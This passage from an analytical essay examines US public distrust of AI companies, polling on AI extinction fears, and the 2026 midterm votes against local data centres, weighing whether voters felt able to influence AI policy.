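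The two answers are consistent. If the head of a tobacco company admitted that cigarettes kill, most people would believe him, since he would lose money by saying so, but they wouldn't put him in charge of reducing smoking.

The Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI, blames the distrust on the warnings. It argues that executives like Amodei sound dishonest when they describe a terrible danger on television and then go back to building AI. The writer asks why they continue if the danger is so grave. Amodei could answer that other companies would build it anyway, but voters may not find that convincing.

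The piece also mentions a July Gallup survey in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. People were therefore distrustful before the September warnings, although executives had issued similar ones since 2023. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily suggests another cause. He connects the frustration with AI to a longstanding distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms, and says the executives' warnings about jobs then reinforced that distrust.

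People who distrust AI companies can turn to the government rather than feel helpless. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting such standards. These majorities are unusually large and suggest that most people think rules would do some good.

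Many people don't trust the politicians who would have to write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI. People therefore seem to have fairly high response efficacy but low political efficacy.

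Someone who distrusts both parties might give up on politics or look for a way around the parties. American states and towns often provide one by letting residents vote directly on some policies.

### Washington and the campaign

National politicians responded to the warnings. Early in September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Trump rejected the idea. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also wanted federal action. Bannon and Sanders, who agree on little else, both took part in the Pro-Human Assembly.

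This gave worried voters something specific to support, which the 2023 statement on extinction had not. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so voters who called their representatives about a bill in September couldn't expect a quick result. A small group held up signs for restrictions on AI outside New York's City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety. A photograph of one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how many Americans protested or wrote letters that autumn.

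Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. It supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told a Newsweek event that some in the industry ask for regulation but don't want much of it. Spending on this scale could discourage people from joining a campaign if they conclude that companies will always outspend them.

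The election of 3 November is the best record of what ordinary people did, because officials counted the votes. No measure on extinction risk seems to have been on the ballot. The closest were local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their systems.

Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

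These results are less representative than they look. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Campaigners are also likely to hold votes where they expect to win. Still, surveys found similar opposition elsewhere. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

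### How much AI mattered to voters

Commentators disagreed about whether this had been an election about AI. One side relied on polls that asked voters to name their most important issue. According to Mills, the Republican polling firm Cygnal ranked AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, but the article argues that data centres mattered anyway, based on exit polls that asked voters how much each issue had affected their choice. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the figures from NBC's exit poll, and Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026) reports on the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 100,000 voters.

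| Poll | What voters were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | What drove their vote | AI: 1% |
| NBC, October (Reason) | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| NBC exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin) | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | Crucial: 23%; a major factor: 33% |
| AP Voter Poll (Boston 25 News) | How much AI mattered to their vote | Crucial: about 25% |

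These results can all be true. If every voter cared most about prices and second most about data centres, nobody would name data centres as the top issue, but everyone could call them a major factor. The rating question also lets people call any number of issues crucial. In the AP poll, roughly 90% rated the cost of living as crucial or major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is weak confirmation, since American networks usually share an exit poll and both figures may come from the same interviews.

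About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in a pre-election survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

The low ranking is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Politico's poll. If 17% of adults, about 45 million people, really thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, it would be odd for hardly any of them to consider it the most important election issue. Some may expect extinction so far in the future that this year's prices matter more. Others may have chosen "almost certain" to show how much they dislike AI, without having thought about a probability. Some may fully believe it but think that no candidate would do anything about it, which would be a form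 of helplessness. We can't tell from the polls how many people fall into each group, because no pollster asked the same people about all of these things.

Voters were also discontented, even though AI was a low priority for them. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. After the 2023 statement, pollsters likewise found broad support for action on AI but little sense that it was urgent. Politicians can satisfy such voters by regulating AI at little political risk, but they may not lose many votes if they don't.

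### Did opposition to data centres win elections?

Some of the Democrats who won in November had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who was elected senator in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Abbott had said the previous year that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that some permits were still being issued, and the state shut down its automatic permit system.

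*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Of those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have helped Democrats, but people may also have adopted their preferred party's position on data centres after deciding how to vote.

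Reason, however, notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that the issue stopped helping them once Republicans had also turned against data centres. This is plausible, but candidates in close or difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and according to the AP poll, inflation accounted for much of that, so data centres may have made no difference to the results in most places.

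Abbott's policy change is probably better evidence of voters' influence than his defeat is. He seems to have thought he could lose the election because of opposition to data centres, and he changed the state policy before anyone had voted. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres before the election, and he won. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo thought both governors were reacting to public pressure, but acknowledged that he hadn't seen either man's private polling.

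### Why people voted against data centres

Not all these votes can be counted as political action against extinction. In the August survey, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities and explained why in their own words. Of their answers, 28% cited environmental harm, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One person in this group wanted AI to be "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to the safety researchers' concern, but the group also includes people who simply dislike AI companies.

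People don't always give their main reason for opposing data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres represent a wider fear of losing jobs to AI, as well as anger about energy prices and powerful technology companies. Some participants in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. This doesn't mean that fear of AI caused the opposition, because a resident whose electricity bill has doubled may come to think badly of AI as a result.

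Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues instead that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct objections to the same industry. Judging by the August survey, this seems right for most people. The article was written before the election, but the ballot results do not contradict it, since vote counts don't show whether a voter was concerned about water or superintelligence.

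The local votes show that people can act even when they have little trust in politicians. A resident who trusted neither party could vote on the data centre herself, without waiting for Congress. She knew what the measure would do, and in a small town her vote was a noticeable share of the total. Like the nuclear freeze votes of 1982, the measures began locally and won support from both parties' voters.

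A town's ban on data centres solves the problem for a voter worried about the local water supply, but it does almost nothing for one worried about extinction, because the company can build somewhere else. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, and that Elon Musk has again suggested putting data centres in space. A national ban would be harder to avoid, and Sanders called for one after the election. The Institute objects that a national ban would take decisions about land away from local communities, including those that want the investment. Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, also opposed it for that reason.

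### Feeling in control

Fortune reports that Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to kill everyone. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that AI would keep evolving. This clearly expresses low self-efficacy, but it comes from one man in an interview that also covered jobs, films and politics. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah in the same report, sounded angry. She objected that the government was letting companies do whatever they want, which implies that it could restrain them.

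Mamo heard something between the two when he advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan. He said voters felt that the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control", though they weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done. Young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, and some had apparently begun to doubt that learning a skill was worth going into debt. Their distress was mostly about work, so the 10% estimates may have had little to do with it.

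These reports do not measure how much influence people believe they have. The September polls covered trust in companies and parties fairly thoroughly, but trusting other people is different from believing in one's own influence. A voter can distrust both parties and still be confident that she can frighten them, as the opponents of data centres seem to have frightened Abbott.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about public issues, has examined American views of AI since 2022. By early December one of its staff was warning in The Contrarian that talk of AI often makes people feel defeated. The writer describes two common ways of thinking, in which AI inevitably brings either progress or an apocalypse. Both make regulation seem pointless because they treat AI as unstoppable. The writer recommends reminding people that humans design AI products and that lawmakers can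 control them, as they control other industries.

The account fits earlier research on climate fatalism, but the article gives no experimental evidence for its claim that such talk reduces demand for regulation. The September polls also fit poorly with that claim, since 86% of Americans still wanted independent safety standards after years of apocalyptic headlines. If talk of doom had persuaded most people that regulation was hopeless, we would expect fewer to want it, though they may have wanted it without expecting to get it.

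The dispute among experts also complicates this advice. People design AI products, but researchers who fear extinction worry that the designers won't be able to control them. A campaigner who shares that fear can't honestly assure people that humans are in control of AI. She can say that humans still decide whether to build more powerful systems, which is true whichever side is right and gives people a decision they can try to influence.

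An estimate like Hubinger's, a 10% chance of extinction, leaves a 90% chance of survival. But a person who accepts that estimate could still feel helpless if she thought nobody could lower the risk, and politicians who support regulation haven't always encouraged her to think anyone can. Van Hollen, who wants mandatory testing, compared the Senate to a glacier beside the "rushing stream" of AI risks. His fellow Democrat Ruben Gallego said neither chamber could match AI's speed. Both may be right, but voters who hear this from their own side have less reason to call their members of Congress.

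The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and by early December the incoming Congress had signalled that it wanted to legislate on AI. At the Newsweek event, Penniman called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Persily supported testing and incident reports, and doubted that existing liability law could deal with an existential risk. Mamo admitted that policymakers didn't yet have robust answers on jobs, the issue that most worried the young workers in Michigan. Any law would probably need some Republican support, because Trump could veto it.
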